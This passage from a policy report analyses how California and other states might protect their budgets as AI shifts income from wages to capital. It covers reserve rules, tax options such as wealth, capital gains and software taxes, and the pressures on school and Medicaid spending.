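| Ceiling | $25bn | $50bn |

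With boom-year deposits of $6.75 billion, a $15 billion fund would reach the new ceiling in about five years. In a year without excess gains the deposit is only $1.9 billion, and at that pace the fund would take almost 19 years. The California Budget & Policy Center calculated that the new formula would have raised the set-aside in only six of the 14 years from 2010-11 to 2023-24, and by less than 2 percent of general fund revenue each time.

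The higher ceiling will matter soon, however. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects the fund to grow from about $11 billion in 2025-26 to nearly $26 billion by the end of 2027-28, or roughly 11 percent of general fund revenue. Under the old rule, required deposits would soon have stopped.

A ceiling doesn't help if the state suspends its deposits, as California did during the boom. It first suspended a $1.6 billion deposit for 2025-26. When revenue beat the forecasts, the formula called for another $5.4 billion for the same year, and in May 2026 the governor proposed suspending that too, while withdrawing $7 billion. These steps and similar ones in 2024-25 left the state's reserves about $20 billion lower than they would have been under the rules.

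The governor could do this because of how the constitution defines a budget emergency. Apart from disasters, an emergency exists when revenue is too low to pay for a previous year's level of spending, even if revenue isn't falling. A state whose spending has grown by $100 billion can therefore have a budget emergency in a year of record revenue, and the more lawmakers spend in one boom, the easier it becomes to suspend saving in the next.

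The 2026 measure keeps this definition and makes an emergency easier to declare. In 2025, Newsom signed the proclamation on 27 June, after the legislature had passed a budget that depended on it. The governor's revised budget in May can now serve as the proclamation. The state still can't suspend the matching debt payments, even in an emergency.

Washington State, like California, has suspended such a rule. It normally sends capital gains tax revenue above a set level to school construction, so that running costs don't depend on it. For 2025 to 2027, the legislature redirected all of it to an account that helps pay for ongoing education spending. The legislature expected this to add $394.6 million to the account, according to the Washington Research Council's *Slower economic activity reduces the revenue forecast* (2026).

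The other obstacle to saving was a limit on state spending that voters approved in 1979. Deposits into the reserve counted as spending, so a large deposit in a boom could push the state over the limit. If the state exceeds the limit for two years in a row, it must return half of the excess to taxpayers and give the other half to schools. Under the 2026 measure, the money counts as spending only when the state takes it out of the reserve.

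Opponents argued in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide that this makes tax rebates less likely. They are right, because money the state saves no longer counts towards the limit that triggers rebates. Others said bigger savings would only encourage state leaders to spend more, according to LAist's *California has more revenue than expected thanks to AI* (2026). The past two years give that worry some support, because lawmakers used the reserve to keep up spending during a boom.

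### Sizing a reserve

An analyst can work out a reserve target in four steps, and California's figures show how much depends on each.

How much a state needs to save depends on the downturn it wants to cover. In May 2026 California's Legislative Analyst's Office warned that a repeat of the dot-com bust could leave a $100 billion revenue shortfall. Even the milder fall of 2022 left income tax revenue $65 billion below the budget's estimates over two years. The state's finance department estimated that a market fall of more than 20 percent would reduce revenue by only $15 billion to $20 billion, but it assumed no recession and counted losses only up to June 2027, and an estimate that stops after a year misses most of the lost revenue.

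Automatic spending cuts offset part of a revenue loss. California's required spending on schools falls by about 40 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, so a $100 billion loss would leave about $60 billion for the rest of the budget to absorb. Schools would lose the other $40 billion, though under the May plan they would have had their own reserve of $10.3 billion.

A savings target can allow for other ways to cover a budget gap, since states can often delay payments or borrow from their own special funds. In February, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) counted $28.3 billion that California had already borrowed in these ways, more than the state held in reserve. That total includes $1.6 billion from moving a payroll into the next budget year, a shift the state has no plan to reverse.

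California had about $20 billion in general-purpose reserves in 2026, equal to a third of the remaining $60 billion and a fifth of the full shortfall.

| Reserve | Amount | Share of $60bn | Share of $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held in 2026 | $20bn | 33 percent | 20 percent |
| With the Legislative Analyst's proposed extra deposit | $40bn | 67 percent | 40 percent |
| Fund at the new 20 percent ceiling | About $46bn | 77 percent | 46 percent |

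The last row assumes general fund tax revenue of about $230 billion. Even a full fund would not cover a repeat of the dot-com bust. *Proposition 2* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office's analysis for voters, similarly reports that in a bad recession or crash, the total loss over a few years can equal half of a year's general fund revenue or more. The state also can't withdraw more than half of the fund in the first year of an emergency. This limit would spread the money over the slump, but it could force cuts in the first year while half the savings remained unspent.

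The office's proposed $20 billion deposit shows what a bigger reserve costs. The office also wanted the state to set aside $4 billion that it would probably owe to schools. Lawmakers could have found about $11 billion by dropping the holding account deposit and the governor's new spending proposals, but they would have needed roughly another $10 billion from cuts, taxes or one-time measures. Anyone who thought a crash unlikely could fairly have called the large deposit a needless budget cut. The state still had about $20 billion in reserves when the office wrote its ballot analysis, so the deposit did not happen.

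New York City's calculation is simpler. The Comptroller's target is the 16 percent of a year's tax revenue that the city lost in past downturns. On tax revenue of $84.4 billion:

0.16 × $84.4 billion = $13.5 billion

The city's rainy day fund held roughly $2 billion in mid-2025, or about 2.4 percent of tax revenue, which leaves it $11.5 billion short. In the Comptroller's scenario of an AI crash, the loss in fiscal 2027 alone is $4.2 billion, about twice what the fund held. The city has drawn on its trust for retired workers' health care in earlier downturns, but it will eventually need that money for retirees. Saving 1 percent of tax revenue a year, about $840 million, would close the gap in almost 14 years, longer than most booms last. Saving 3 percent a year would close it in four and a half years.

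New York City's 16 percent savings target is a much smaller share of revenue than California's likely loss, mainly because about half of the city's tax revenue comes from the property tax and other sources that respond slowly or weakly to the stock market. A state without a similar share of steady revenue would save far too little if it adopted the same target.

### Why a reserve only postpones base erosion

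These targets all assume that revenue will recover. It normally does after a crash, as State A's did in the first section's example, so a fund twice as large covers twice the loss.

With a shrinking tax base like State B's, the gap grows every year. Suppose the state with $230 billion of revenue falls behind its spending by a further 1 percent of that revenue each year. The gap is $2.3 billion in the first year, $4.6 billion in the second and $6.9 billion in the third. The total after n years is:

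Total gap = $2.3 billion × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

After five years the state has used $34.5 billion. After six it would need $48.3 billion, so the full fund of $46 billion runs out during the sixth year, when the yearly gap is $13.8 billion. Doubling the fund to $92 billion would make it last only until the ninth year, when the gap is $20.7 billion. Each extra year costs more than the last, and the state still has to close the whole gap when the money is gone.

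The deposit rule could also work badly if AI permanently moved income from wages to capital gains. The rule treats capital gains revenue above 8 percent of the total as temporary, an assumption that held after each of the last three booms. With a permanent shift, the excess would appear every year while withholding shrank, and the rule would require the state to save money it needed to replace lost wage tax. The governor would probably declare an emergency and suspend the deposits, with better reason than in 2026.

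California will face a version of this problem even without a crash or any effect of AI on wages. The fund should hold nearly $26 billion by the end of 2027-28, but deficits are forecast to exceed $15 billion a year after that. The state could withdraw at most $13 billion in the first year, which would not cover that year's deficit, and the fund would run out before the end of the second. The Legislative Analyst's Office therefore advises lawmakers to put any unexpected revenue into reserves or debt repayment, and to start choosing lasting spending cuts or tax increases now, while tax collections are still strong.

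## Changing what the state taxes

When the tax base is shrinking, a reserve can only delay a shortfall, so a state that expects wages to fall has to change what it taxes. In 2026, voters and lawmakers made several decisions about what to tax. California made its top income tax rates permanent, extended its sales tax to software, rejected a tax on billionaires' wealth and banned new taxes of that kind. Washington kept a new tax on incomes above $1 million.

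None of the options passes all four tests that help in comparing them: whether the tax would still bring in money if wages shrank, how much its revenue swings, who pays, and whether one state can enforce it alone.

| Option | Revenue if wages shrink | Stability | Who pays | Can one state enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter income tax rates | Weak | Better than graduated rates | More from ordinary workers | Yes |
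| Higher rates on top earners | Good if owners live in the state and sell | Poor | About the top 2 percent | Mostly |
| Separate capital gains tax | Good on the same condition | Very poor | A small number of investors | Only on residents |
| Wealth tax | Good, since it covers unsold shares | Poor | A few hundred billionaires | With difficulty |
| Company tax based on sales | Good only if jobs disappear nationwide | Poor | Shareholders and customers, many elsewhere | Yes |
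| Property tax on data centres | Good only where companies build | Fair | Owners of the centres | Yes, once built |
| Sales tax on software and AI services | Modest, but grows with AI use | Good | Consumers and businesses | Yes |
| Tax on computing or AI output | Untested | Untested | Developers or users | Output perhaps, computing hardly |

Many of the judgements about California come from *Comparing Options to Raise and Lower Taxes* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026), for which five economists ranked the options individually and then agreed on a consensus. The rankings are relative, so a low ranking means that a tax is riskier than the alternatives, not that it would severely damage the economy.

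### Flatter income tax rates

Suppose a state's residents have 90 in wages and 10 in capital gains. A graduated tax that averages 5 percent on wages and 13 percent on gains raises 5.8, the same as a flat tax of 5.8 percent on both. The table uses the same assumptions as before, that revenue from taxing wages swings by 3 percent a year and revenue from taxing gains by 30 percent, with a correlation of 0.5.

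| | Graduated tax | Flat tax |
|---|---|---|
| Typical yearly swing in revenue | 8.1 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Revenue if 20 of wages becomes gains the state can tax | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Revenue if 20 of wages becomes gains the state can't tax | 4.8 | 4.6 |

The flat tax is much steadier than the graduated tax, but workers pay 16 percent more under it and investors pay less than half as much. It also raises less than the graduated tax after wages shrink, whether or not the state can tax the new gains.

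North Carolina's voters cut the constitutional maximum for income taxes from 7 to 3.5 percent in November 2026, according to *5 states vote for major changes to income tax* (Marsden, 2026). The state's flat personal rate is due to fall to 3.49 percent in 2027, so lawmakers could then raise it by only 0.01 percentage points. Iowa's voters also made increases harder, by requiring a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

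California once considered a flatter tax to stabilize its revenue. In 2009 the Commission on the 21st Century Economy, appointed by Governor Schwarzenegger and legislative leaders, proposed an income tax with two rates, 2.75 and 6.5 percent. It also proposed replacing the corporation tax and most of the state sales tax with a tax of up to 4 percent on businesses' net receipts, meaning their sales minus their purchases from other businesses. The legislature never adopted the plan.

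The net receipts tax is more interesting now than it was then because a company's wages and profits both come out of its net receipts. The tax would collect the same amount from $100 of those receipts whether the company paid the money to an engineer or kept it as profit. But it would not replace the lost income tax on the engineer's pay.

### Higher rates on top earners

On 3 November 2026, California voters approved Proposition 3, which makes permanent the top income tax rates they introduced in 2012 and extended in 2016 until 2030. The higher rates have raised about $120 billion since 2012, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *Voter-Approved Top Tax Rates Have Generated Nearly $120 Billion*.

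The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 3* (2026) estimates that the income tax rates the measure extends bring in about $5 billion in a weak year and $15 billion in a strong one. That is a drop of about two thirds, whereas California's total income tax revenue fell by about a quarter in past downturns. Proposition 3 adds no new revenue, but without it the state would have lost the revenue from these rates starting in 2031.

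The Legislative Analyst's Office compared keeping the top rates with alternatives including a sales tax increase of 1.25 percentage points. Revenue from the sales tax increase would be steady and easy to forecast, but it would grow more slowly than the economy, while revenue from the top rates grows much faster than the economy. The increase would also fall mainly on individuals earning $250,000 or less. A budget office would favour the sales tax if it were worried about a crash, and the top rates if it were worried about a lasting move of income to shareholders.

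Washington has no general income tax, but in 2026 its legislature passed a 9.9 percent tax on income above $1 million. The tax takes effect on 1 January 2028, and the first returns are due in 2029. In November 2026 voters rejected Initiative 645, which would have repealed it. Americans For Tax Fairness (2026), a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, cites a projection that the tax will raise $3.1 billion in its first year.

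Because the tax applies only to income above $1 million, revenue from it swings more than income does. A Washington resident with an income of $1.5 million would owe 9.9 percent of $500,000, or $49,500. If that income fell by a fifth, to $1.2 million, the tax would fall by 60 percent, to $19,800. The state may never collect the tax, because it still faces a court challenge, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Voters Upheld Washington 'Millionaires Tax.' Will Courts Do the Same?*. Washington's Supreme Court ruled in 1933 that income is property, and the state constitution requires uniform tax rates on property.

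Colorado's voters replaced a flat 4.4 percent tax with six rates from 3.7 to 8.4 percent, starting in 2027. People with taxable income below $510,834 should pay less, and the state expects nearly $2 billion of extra revenue in its first full budget year. Under the new rates, revenue will rise more if AI enriches shareholders in Colorado, but it will also fall more if their shares crash.

Support for such taxes has limits, even in California, where voters in 2022 rejected an extra tax on incomes above $2 million that would have paid for electric cars (Ronayne 2022, *Environmental groups wanted to hit California's wealthy with an extra tax*).

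### Separate taxes on capital gains

A state can also tax capital gains on their own. Since 2022, Washington has taxed long-term gains above $250,000 at 7 percent, with the threshold rising with inflation. In 2025 the legislature added 2.9 percent on gains above $1 million. The state's Supreme Court upheld the original tax in 2023 as a tax on the sale of an asset, not on income, and voters rejected a repeal in 2024.

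Washington's capital gains tax raises more money if income moves from wages to gains, and ordinary workers don't pay it. But its revenue is very unstable. The state collected nearly $800 million on gains from 2022 and a little over half as much on gains from 2023, although share prices rose that year.

Very rich people can also easily avoid Washington's capital gains tax by moving out of the state. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, announced a move from Seattle to Miami in November 2023 and sold about $8.5 billion of Amazon shares the following February. At 7 percent, the tax would have been about $600 million, three quarters of what Washington collected from everyone in the tax's first year. The state lost that revenue, though it is unclear how much the tax influenced his move, since Bezos gave family and work as his reasons.

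California already taxes capital gains as ordinary income, so a separate capital gains tax there would matter less than closing gaps in the existing one. The Legislative Analyst's Office examined taxing heirs on gains measured from the original purchase price, which would end the exemption for gains that built up before the owner's death. It expects the change to raise between $1 billion and $3 billion a year, mostly from wealthy people. Revenue would be very hard to predict, and some wealthy residents might leave.

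### A tax on wealth

A wealth tax would apply to gains on assets that the owner never sells. Proposition 40, on California's November 2026 ballot, would have charged a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. It exempted real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. A founder with $10 billion of unsold shares owes no income tax on their rise in value, but would have owed $500 million under the proposition.

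The tax would have applied to a person's whole fortune, phasing in between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*. Someone whose wealth grew from $1 billion to $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million more. The money would have gone into a separate fund, with 90% for health care, so lawmakers could not have used it freely to close a budget gap. A one-time tax also can't make up for a permanent loss of wage taxes.

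Estimates of the tax's yield varied widely. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026) put it at tens of billions of dollars over several years, with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax if billionaires left or rearranged their finances. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) describes two conflicting studies. A National Bureau of Economic Research study, co-written by one of the measure's drafters, put the yield at about $100 billion. A Hoover Institution study put it at about $30 billion and estimated the lasting effect on the state's finances at minus $38.9 billion.

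The Hoover result implies about $69 billion of lost income tax. According to the first study, California's billionaires pay about $3.2 billion a year, so the state would have to lose all of it for more than 21 years to reach that total. The Hoover estimate must therefore assume that billionaires pay more than $3.2 billion a year, or count losses decades ahead. If the state actually lost $1 billion a year, a tax that raised only $30 billion would still cover 30 years of losses.

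Voters rejected the tax by 52.9 to 47.1 percent in the count of 9 November. Opponents outspent supporters more than ten to one, according to LAist. The health workers' union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028.

The union will face a new obstacle, because voters narrowly approved Proposition 42 in the same election. It bars new state taxes on owning personal property, which the California Secretary of State's *Official Title and Summary* says includes business interests, intellectual property and financial assets. It also restricts taxes on past conduct, a provision aimed at Proposition 40's backdated residency rule. Voters would have to amend the constitution again before the state could adopt any future wealth tax.

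### Do high earners leave?

Research on ordinary millionaires suggests that a few move to lower their taxes. Young, Varner and colleagues (2016), in *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite*, studied 45 million American tax records covering 13 years. About 2.4 percent of people with incomes above $1 million moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 percent of the whole population. The millionaires who moved tended to choose lower-tax states, mainly Florida.

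In *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners*, Rauh and Shyu found a larger response to California's 2012 tax increase. An extra 0.8 percent of top-bracket taxpayers left the state the following year. Those who stayed also reported less income, and the two responses together cost the state about 45 percent of the extra revenue in the first year and about 60 percent within two years.

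The increase still raised revenue. The rate on income above $1 million rose from 10.3 to 13.3 percent, so the state would have lost money only if taxable income above that threshold had fallen by more than 23 percent (3 ÷ 13.3). A loss of 45 percent of the extra revenue implies that this income fell by about 10 percent. A further one-point surcharge would raise no extra revenue if it reduced this income by just 7 percent (1 ÷ 14.3).

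Billionaires facing a wealth tax are a different case. They pay about 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in California income tax, so a one-time 5 percent charge equals roughly 25 years of those payments. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, started moving away before the January 2026 cutoff, and the Hoover study concluded that nearly 30 percent of the tax base had already left. Others stayed, including Mark Zuckerberg, who committed to remain in California for eight years in return for Meta shares without voting rights, which he could sell to pay the tax.

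The estimates range from under 1 percent of top-bracket taxpayers to nearly a third of billionaires' taxable wealth, depending mostly on the size of the tax and how wealthy the taxpayers are. The two studies of income taxes use data from before remote work became common. *State and Local Tax Policy in a Time of Telework* (Agrawal and Chen, 2026) found that remote workers are more likely than others to move between states, and cut their state taxes by more when they do. Many of the engineers whose stock pay supports California's budget could work remotely.

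### Company taxes based on sales

California's profit tax depends on where a company's customers are, not where its staff work, so it is one of the few taxes on capital that a single state can enforce well.

People outside California also bear part of the cost. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects companies to pass some of a rate increase on to customers, including those elsewhere, through higher prices, and to pay the rest from the returns of shareholders, many of whom live outside the state. The office is concerned that some companies might stop selling in California if the tax rose too far.

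A higher corporate tax rate would recover little of the lost income tax if the jobs disappeared only in California. For a company with 12 percent of its sales in the state, raising the rate from 8.84 to 10.84 percent would recover another 24 cents of the $9.30 in income tax lost on each $100 of an engineer's pay. If job losses were spread evenly across the country, a rate of 9.3 percent would make up the whole loss.

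California could also widen its tax base by ending the water's edge election, which lets multinational companies count only the profits and sales of their American operations. Some use accounting to book profits abroad, and ending the election would stop that. It would also require a lot of new bookkeeping, and other countries might object to California taxing profits earned within their borders.

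The legislature has already made the second change. The $5 million cap on a company's yearly tax credits was due to end after 2026, but a law that Governor Newsom signed on 29 June 2026 extends it through 2029, according to EY's *California legislature approves budget trailer bill that would tax digital software* (2026). From 2030, credits can cover up to 70 percent of a company's tax. A company that owes $100 million before credits will pay at least $95 million in 2029 and at least $30 million in 2030. Companies can choose to have part of the credits they give up before 2030 refunded later.

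Revenue from the corporate income tax is unstable because profits can vanish in a bad year. Raising the rate would make the problem worse for a state worried mainly about swings in revenue.

### Property tax on data centres

AI runs on costly processors in large buildings, and the processors are very expensive to move once installed. California's counties already tax buildings and business equipment. At the state's basic rate of 1 percent, the owner of a data centre with a $1 billion building and $3 billion of servers would pay $40 million in the first year.

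The servers wear out quickly. If they lose a fifth of their original value each year, the tax on them falls from $30 million to $6 million by the fifth year, unless the owner replaces them. The tax on the building brings in a steady $10 million or more, but the rest of the revenue depends on continued spending on AI.

The extra property tax from a data centre goes to local governments, not to the state's general fund. The state benefits indirectly, because schools receive about 40 percent of the extra tax and the state can then spend less on them. The county with the data centre may be hundreds of miles from the city that lost the engineers.

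California limits increases in a property's taxable value to 2 percent a year until someone buys it. The Legislative Analyst's Office examined taxing all business property at market value instead. This could raise $10 billion to $15 billion a year but would need a constitutional amendment. Most of the money would come from property owners have held for a long time. A data centre built in 2026 already has a taxable value close to its cost, so the change would raise little additional revenue from the AI boom.

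Property can't move, but companies choose where to build it. Many states exempt data centres' equipment from sales tax to attract them, and if a state taxed data centres heavily, companies would probably build the next ones elsewhere.

### The argument for taxing consumption

Economists who expect AI to displace workers often recommend taxing what people spend. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) sets out the argument as it applies to national governments. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

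About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from labour. If AI reduces demand for workers, that tax base shrinks, but people still spend whatever income they receive, whether wages, dividends or gains from selling shares. A tax on spending therefore keeps raising revenue when income moves from wages to capital. It also exempts business investment, so companies keep building the machines that make the economy grow.

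Economists usually favor taxing all goods at the same rate, because uneven rates add to the harm taxes already do to the incentive to work. Korinek and Lockwood argue that this reason weakens if fewer people work for a living, and that governments could then put higher rates on things that are hard to hide, such as digital services.

Consumption taxes fall more heavily on poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood write that a government can offset this by taxing each person's income minus savings at rates that rise with the amount, or by using the revenue to support people on low incomes. If AI systems ever ran companies and reinvested most of the surplus, consumption taxes might not be enough, and governments might have to tax the resources those systems accumulate.

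A sales tax lets a state collect from people whom its income tax misses. Someone who borrows against shares to buy a car pays sales tax on the car, and a retired person pays it when spending money from a pension fund that owes no tax on its gains.

But a state can still lose sales tax when wages shrink. A California worker who spends $40 of each $100 of pay on taxable goods brings the state's general fund $1.58. If the $100 goes to a wealthy shareholder who spends $10 of it on taxable goods in California, the fund gets 39 cents. If the shareholder lives in New York, the fund gets nothing.

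Another weakness of California's sales tax is that it covers goods but leaves out most services. The Legislative Analyst's Office judges that extending it to repairs, entertainment and other household services would give the state steady revenue that grows with the economy, though ordinary Californians would pay most of the cost.

### California's software tax

California has charged sales tax on software sold on a disc but not on the same program when downloaded. In May 2026 the governor proposed taxing downloads too, and a law signed in June taxes both from 1 January 2027. The law also covers programs that customers use over the internet, and EY advises companies to check whether it applies to their AI-enabled products. Custom software, digital books, video games and some digital infrastructure remain exempt.

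The state expects the tax on software sales to raise $900 million a year for the general fund and $1.1 billion for local governments. The Legislative Analyst's Office considers these estimates reasonable, though actual revenue could differ by hundreds of millions of dollars. At the general fund's rate of 3.9375 percent, $900 million implies about $23 billion in taxable software sales. Those sales would have to be almost 17 times as large for the general fund's share to cover a $15 billion deficit.

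The tax recovers some money when a company buys AI to replace staff. Suppose a California company replaces $100 of an engineer's pay with $40 of AI services.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income tax the state loses | $9.30 |
| Sales tax the state collects on the AI services | $1.58 |
| Company tax on the remaining profit, with 12 percent of sales in California | $0.60 |
| Share of the loss the state recovers | 23 percent |

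Local governments collect another $1.93. Without the software tax, the state would recover only 64 cents, or 7 percent.

Most of that gain depends on taxing business purchases, which economists dislike. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects a large share of the new tax to fall on software that businesses buy. Businesses pass such taxes on to customers, and a company that writes its own software avoids the tax while a rival that buys it pays. Most rich countries prevent these problems with a value-added tax, which lets each business reclaim the tax on its purchases. The office recommends exempting business purchases or taxing them at a lower rate, as Connecticut, Iowa, Maryland and New Jersey do, and extending the tax to other digital products instead.

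Korinek and Lockwood also want states to exempt business purchases from sales tax. This would improve the tax, but a state would then collect nothing on the AI services a business buys to replace an engineer.

The tax is fairly easy to enforce because the rate depends on the customer's address, not on where the seller's servers are. State officials still have to write detailed rules for dividing the purchases of companies with offices in several states. If staff in California use 300 of a company's 1,000 licences, for example, the company should owe California tax on 30 percent of the price.

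### Taxes on computing and AI output

Senators Bernie Sanders and Mark Kelly are among the politicians who have proposed taxes aimed directly at AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has supported the idea. Korinek and Lockwood classify such taxes by what they fall on. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, works like a sales tax if only consumers pay it. A tax on processors or robots falls on investment, and Korinek and Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

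The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, opposes all such taxes. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu argues that there is no evidence yet of mass job losses, that countries slow to adopt new technology have fallen behind, and that the corporate income tax already covers AI companies' profits. Sanders and others say that tax law favours machines over workers. Muresianu replies that companies can deduct wages in full immediately but must spread deductions for many long-lived assets over years.

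Muresianu also argues that faster growth should improve public finances, because labour's share of income after subtracting depreciation and production taxes has stayed near 70 percent since 1940. This measure is useful for a state because processors lose value quickly and companies deduct that loss from their taxable profit. If labour's share of total output falls because companies are replacing worn-out processors, the state loses wage tax without gaining much profit to tax.

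Muresianu lists Korinek and Lockwood among the supporters of taxes on robots, but in their 2026 article they reject taxes on owning robots for now. All three want to shift to consumption taxes and to tax companies on unusually high profits rather than ordinary returns. Muresianu disagrees with Korinek and Lockwood mainly about whether AI will erode taxes on labour and whether consumer AI services should have their own tax.

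The case against taxing computing is stronger for states than for the country as a whole. A data centre in Nevada can serve customers in Los Angeles, so if California taxed computing, it would lose the centre and still use the AI. Proposition 42 would probably also bar California from a new state tax on owning AI processors, which are personal property, or trained models, which are intellectual property.

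A tax on output sold to Californians is more practical, but a fixed fee would be hard to set. If a million tokens cost $10, a fee of $1 adds 10 percent. If competition cuts the cost to $1, the same fee doubles the price. A percentage tax avoids that problem, and California's software tax is already close to one.

### What one state can do alone

Agrawal and Fox argue that AI strengthens the old trade-offs that states face. Land, customers and everyday spending are unlikely to leave a state that taxes them, but those taxes raise less from the very rich. A state can tax wealthy investors more heavily, but they can move, and their incomes swing with the market. AI makes the choice more pressing by moving income towards the people who are hardest to tax.

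Cooperation among states has eased the same problem before. For years, states could not make out-of-state online shops collect their sales tax. In 2018 the Supreme Court allowed it in *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, partly because South Dakota had joined an agreement among states that simplified the rules for sellers. California's new software tax will be harder for companies to apply because its rules for deciding where a sale takes place differ from that agreement's.

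A federal tax would remove the incentive to move between states, and Newsom has called for a federal minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million. But the revenue would go to the federal government, and states would gain only if Congress shared it.

A state acting alone can spread its risks across several taxes. One option that the Legislative Analyst's Office examined would raise all personal income tax bills by 3 percent, the company tax rate by 3 percentage points and the sales tax by half a cent. The revenue would grow about as fast as the economy and vary less than revenue from top earners alone, though ordinary Californians would pay a meaningful part of it. The option would bring in $10 billion to $15 billion a year, less than the yearly deficits the office expects from 2028-29 on.

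## Protecting public services and the agencies that oversee AI

California may have to cut services even without a crash, because tax increases alone may not close its deficits. Cuts rarely fall evenly, and California's constitution protects school funding, while health care, child care and universities have less protection. The small offices that enforce rules on AI companies are also vulnerable to cuts, unless the companies pay for them.

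### What a state does before it cuts services

To close a budget gap, governors and legislatures usually start with the measures voters are least likely to notice. They spend reserves or skip deposits into them, then delay payments and borrow from other state accounts, and reduce services last. No law requires this order, but they tend to follow it because drawing on a reserve hurts nobody that year, while cutting child care hurts families immediately.

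California followed this order even during the AI boom. The governor's May 2026 plan included $14 billion of measures to balance the budget. The Legislative Analyst's Office broke these measures down by type. The figures in the last two rows are approximate.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Skipping deposits into the rainy day fund | More than $5 billion |
| Paying schools less than the required amount for now | $4 billion |
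| Raising more from taxes | $2 billion |
| Paying for services from other state accounts | $2 billion |
| Reducing services | $0.7 billion |

Service reductions made up only about 5 percent of the total. They included a smaller cost-of-living increase for child care, which saved $50 million. In June the legislature and the governor delayed or weakened some of the proposed cuts to safety net programmes and dropped others, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026).

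The $4 billion is a form of borrowing from schools. The state would owe them the money later if revenue for 2025-26 met the forecast. If revenue fell short, the required amount and the debt would both fall, so schools carry part of the risk that the forecast is too high.

Most of these measures work only once. A state that skips deposits and borrows in a boom has less to use in a slump, so California would make cuts sooner after the next crash than if it had saved.

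### Why schools lose less than other services

Proposition 98, which California's voters approved in 1988, sets minimum funding for schools and community colleges through formulas in the state constitution. State taxes and local property taxes both count towards it. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office put the minimum for 2026-27 at $117.8 billion.

The Assembly Budget Committee's *Highlights of the Governor’s Proposed 2026-27 May Revision* (2026) shows how differently the two parts of the general fund were due to change in one year.

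| General fund spending | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools and community colleges under Proposition 98 | $87.6bn | $92.0bn | +5.0 percent |
| Everything else | $158.2bn | $154.6bn | −2.3 percent |
| Total | $245.8bn | $246.6bn | +0.3 percent |

The guaranteed minimum for schools drops by about 40 cents for each dollar of revenue the state loses, so it does not protect them from the loss. Based on the 2026-27 figures, a $10 billion loss would cut general fund money for schools by 4.3 percent and for other services by 3.9 percent.

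In a structural deficit, the cost of health care and other programmes has outgrown steady revenue. The minimum for schools stays unchanged, so the whole gap falls on other spending. California's projected deficits are mostly of this type. A $15 billion gap equals almost 10 percent of the $154.6 billion the state planned to spend outside Proposition 98. The $30 billion gap in the crash scenario equals about 19 percent, and it too falls entirely on that spending because the forecast already allows for the lower school minimum.

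Lawmakers can suspend the guarantee for a year with a two-thirds vote in each house, but this creates a political fight with parents and teachers' unions, and the state generally has to restore the funding later.

The formula would also send schools about 40 cents of each new dollar in the general fund, so the state would have to raise about $25 billion in taxes to cover a $15 billion gap elsewhere. That probably helps explain why Gabriel Petek, the Legislative Analyst, said that closing such a gap would take either a new tax larger than the one on top earners or ending nearly every service expansion since 2019-20. According to Yu, those expansions include extending Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid, to undocumented adults.

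That extension is an obvious target for budget writers because the state pays nearly all of its cost. The federal government pays at least half the cost for most other Medi-Cal patients, so California would have to cut at least $2 billion of their care to save $1 billion. A state looking for savings therefore has a financial reason to cut the services that people can't get from any other government.

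Schools also have their own reserve. California created a similar reserve for safety net programmes, to help pay for health care and cash aid when more people claim them in a recession, but its balance was zero.

Schools in other states often have weaker guarantees. Places with many industrial robots made most of their spending cuts in schools.

### Need rises as revenue falls

When people lose their jobs, many also lose their health insurance, and some become eligible for Medicaid. A state can't close the programme to new applicants when its budget is tight, because federal rules require it to enrol everyone who qualifies.

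The cost depends on who loses work. The table compares 10,000 call-centre workers with 10,000 engineers in California whose jobs disappear. It uses the 2025 tax schedule and assumes that Medicaid costs $8,000 a year per person and that half of the call-centre workers and a tenth of the engineers join it. The federal government pays 90 percent of Medicaid costs for most adults whom states added under the 2010 health care law, and usually half for others in California.

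| | Call-centre workers | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable income before, per person | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Income tax the state loses | $15 million | $104 million |
| People joining Medicaid | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| State's Medicaid cost if Washington pays half | $20 million | $4 million |
| State's Medicaid cost if Washington pays 90 percent | $4 million | $0.8 million |

When engineers lose their jobs, the state loses mainly tax revenue. For call-centre staff, the state's extra Medicaid spending could range from a quarter of the lost tax to more than all of it. An analyst who looked only at revenue would miss much of the cost of losing low-paid jobs and conclude that the state could largely ignore it.

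Unemployment benefits don't have the same direct effect, because states pay them from a separate tax on employers. But displaced workers may also claim cash aid or enrol in community colleges to retrain. Those colleges share the Proposition 98 minimum with schools, so a fall in revenue could lower their funding just as more students enrol. In Windfall Trust's simulations, the cost of supporting displaced workers almost doubled the worst loss.

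Federal aid covered part of such costs during the pandemic, but federal policy is now adding to them. H.R. 1, the 2025 tax and spending law, raised California's costs by an estimated $1.3 billion, according to CalChamber Alert's *Legislative Analyst Details State's Fiscal Outlook, Budget Problem* (2025). The California Budget & Policy Center's *Understanding the Governor's 2026-27 May Revision* adds that the state is losing billions of dollars in federal money and that residents face new limits on health care and food aid. If AI caused a wave of job losses, workers would therefore have a weaker safety net than they had in 2020.

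### Who pays for state oversight of AI

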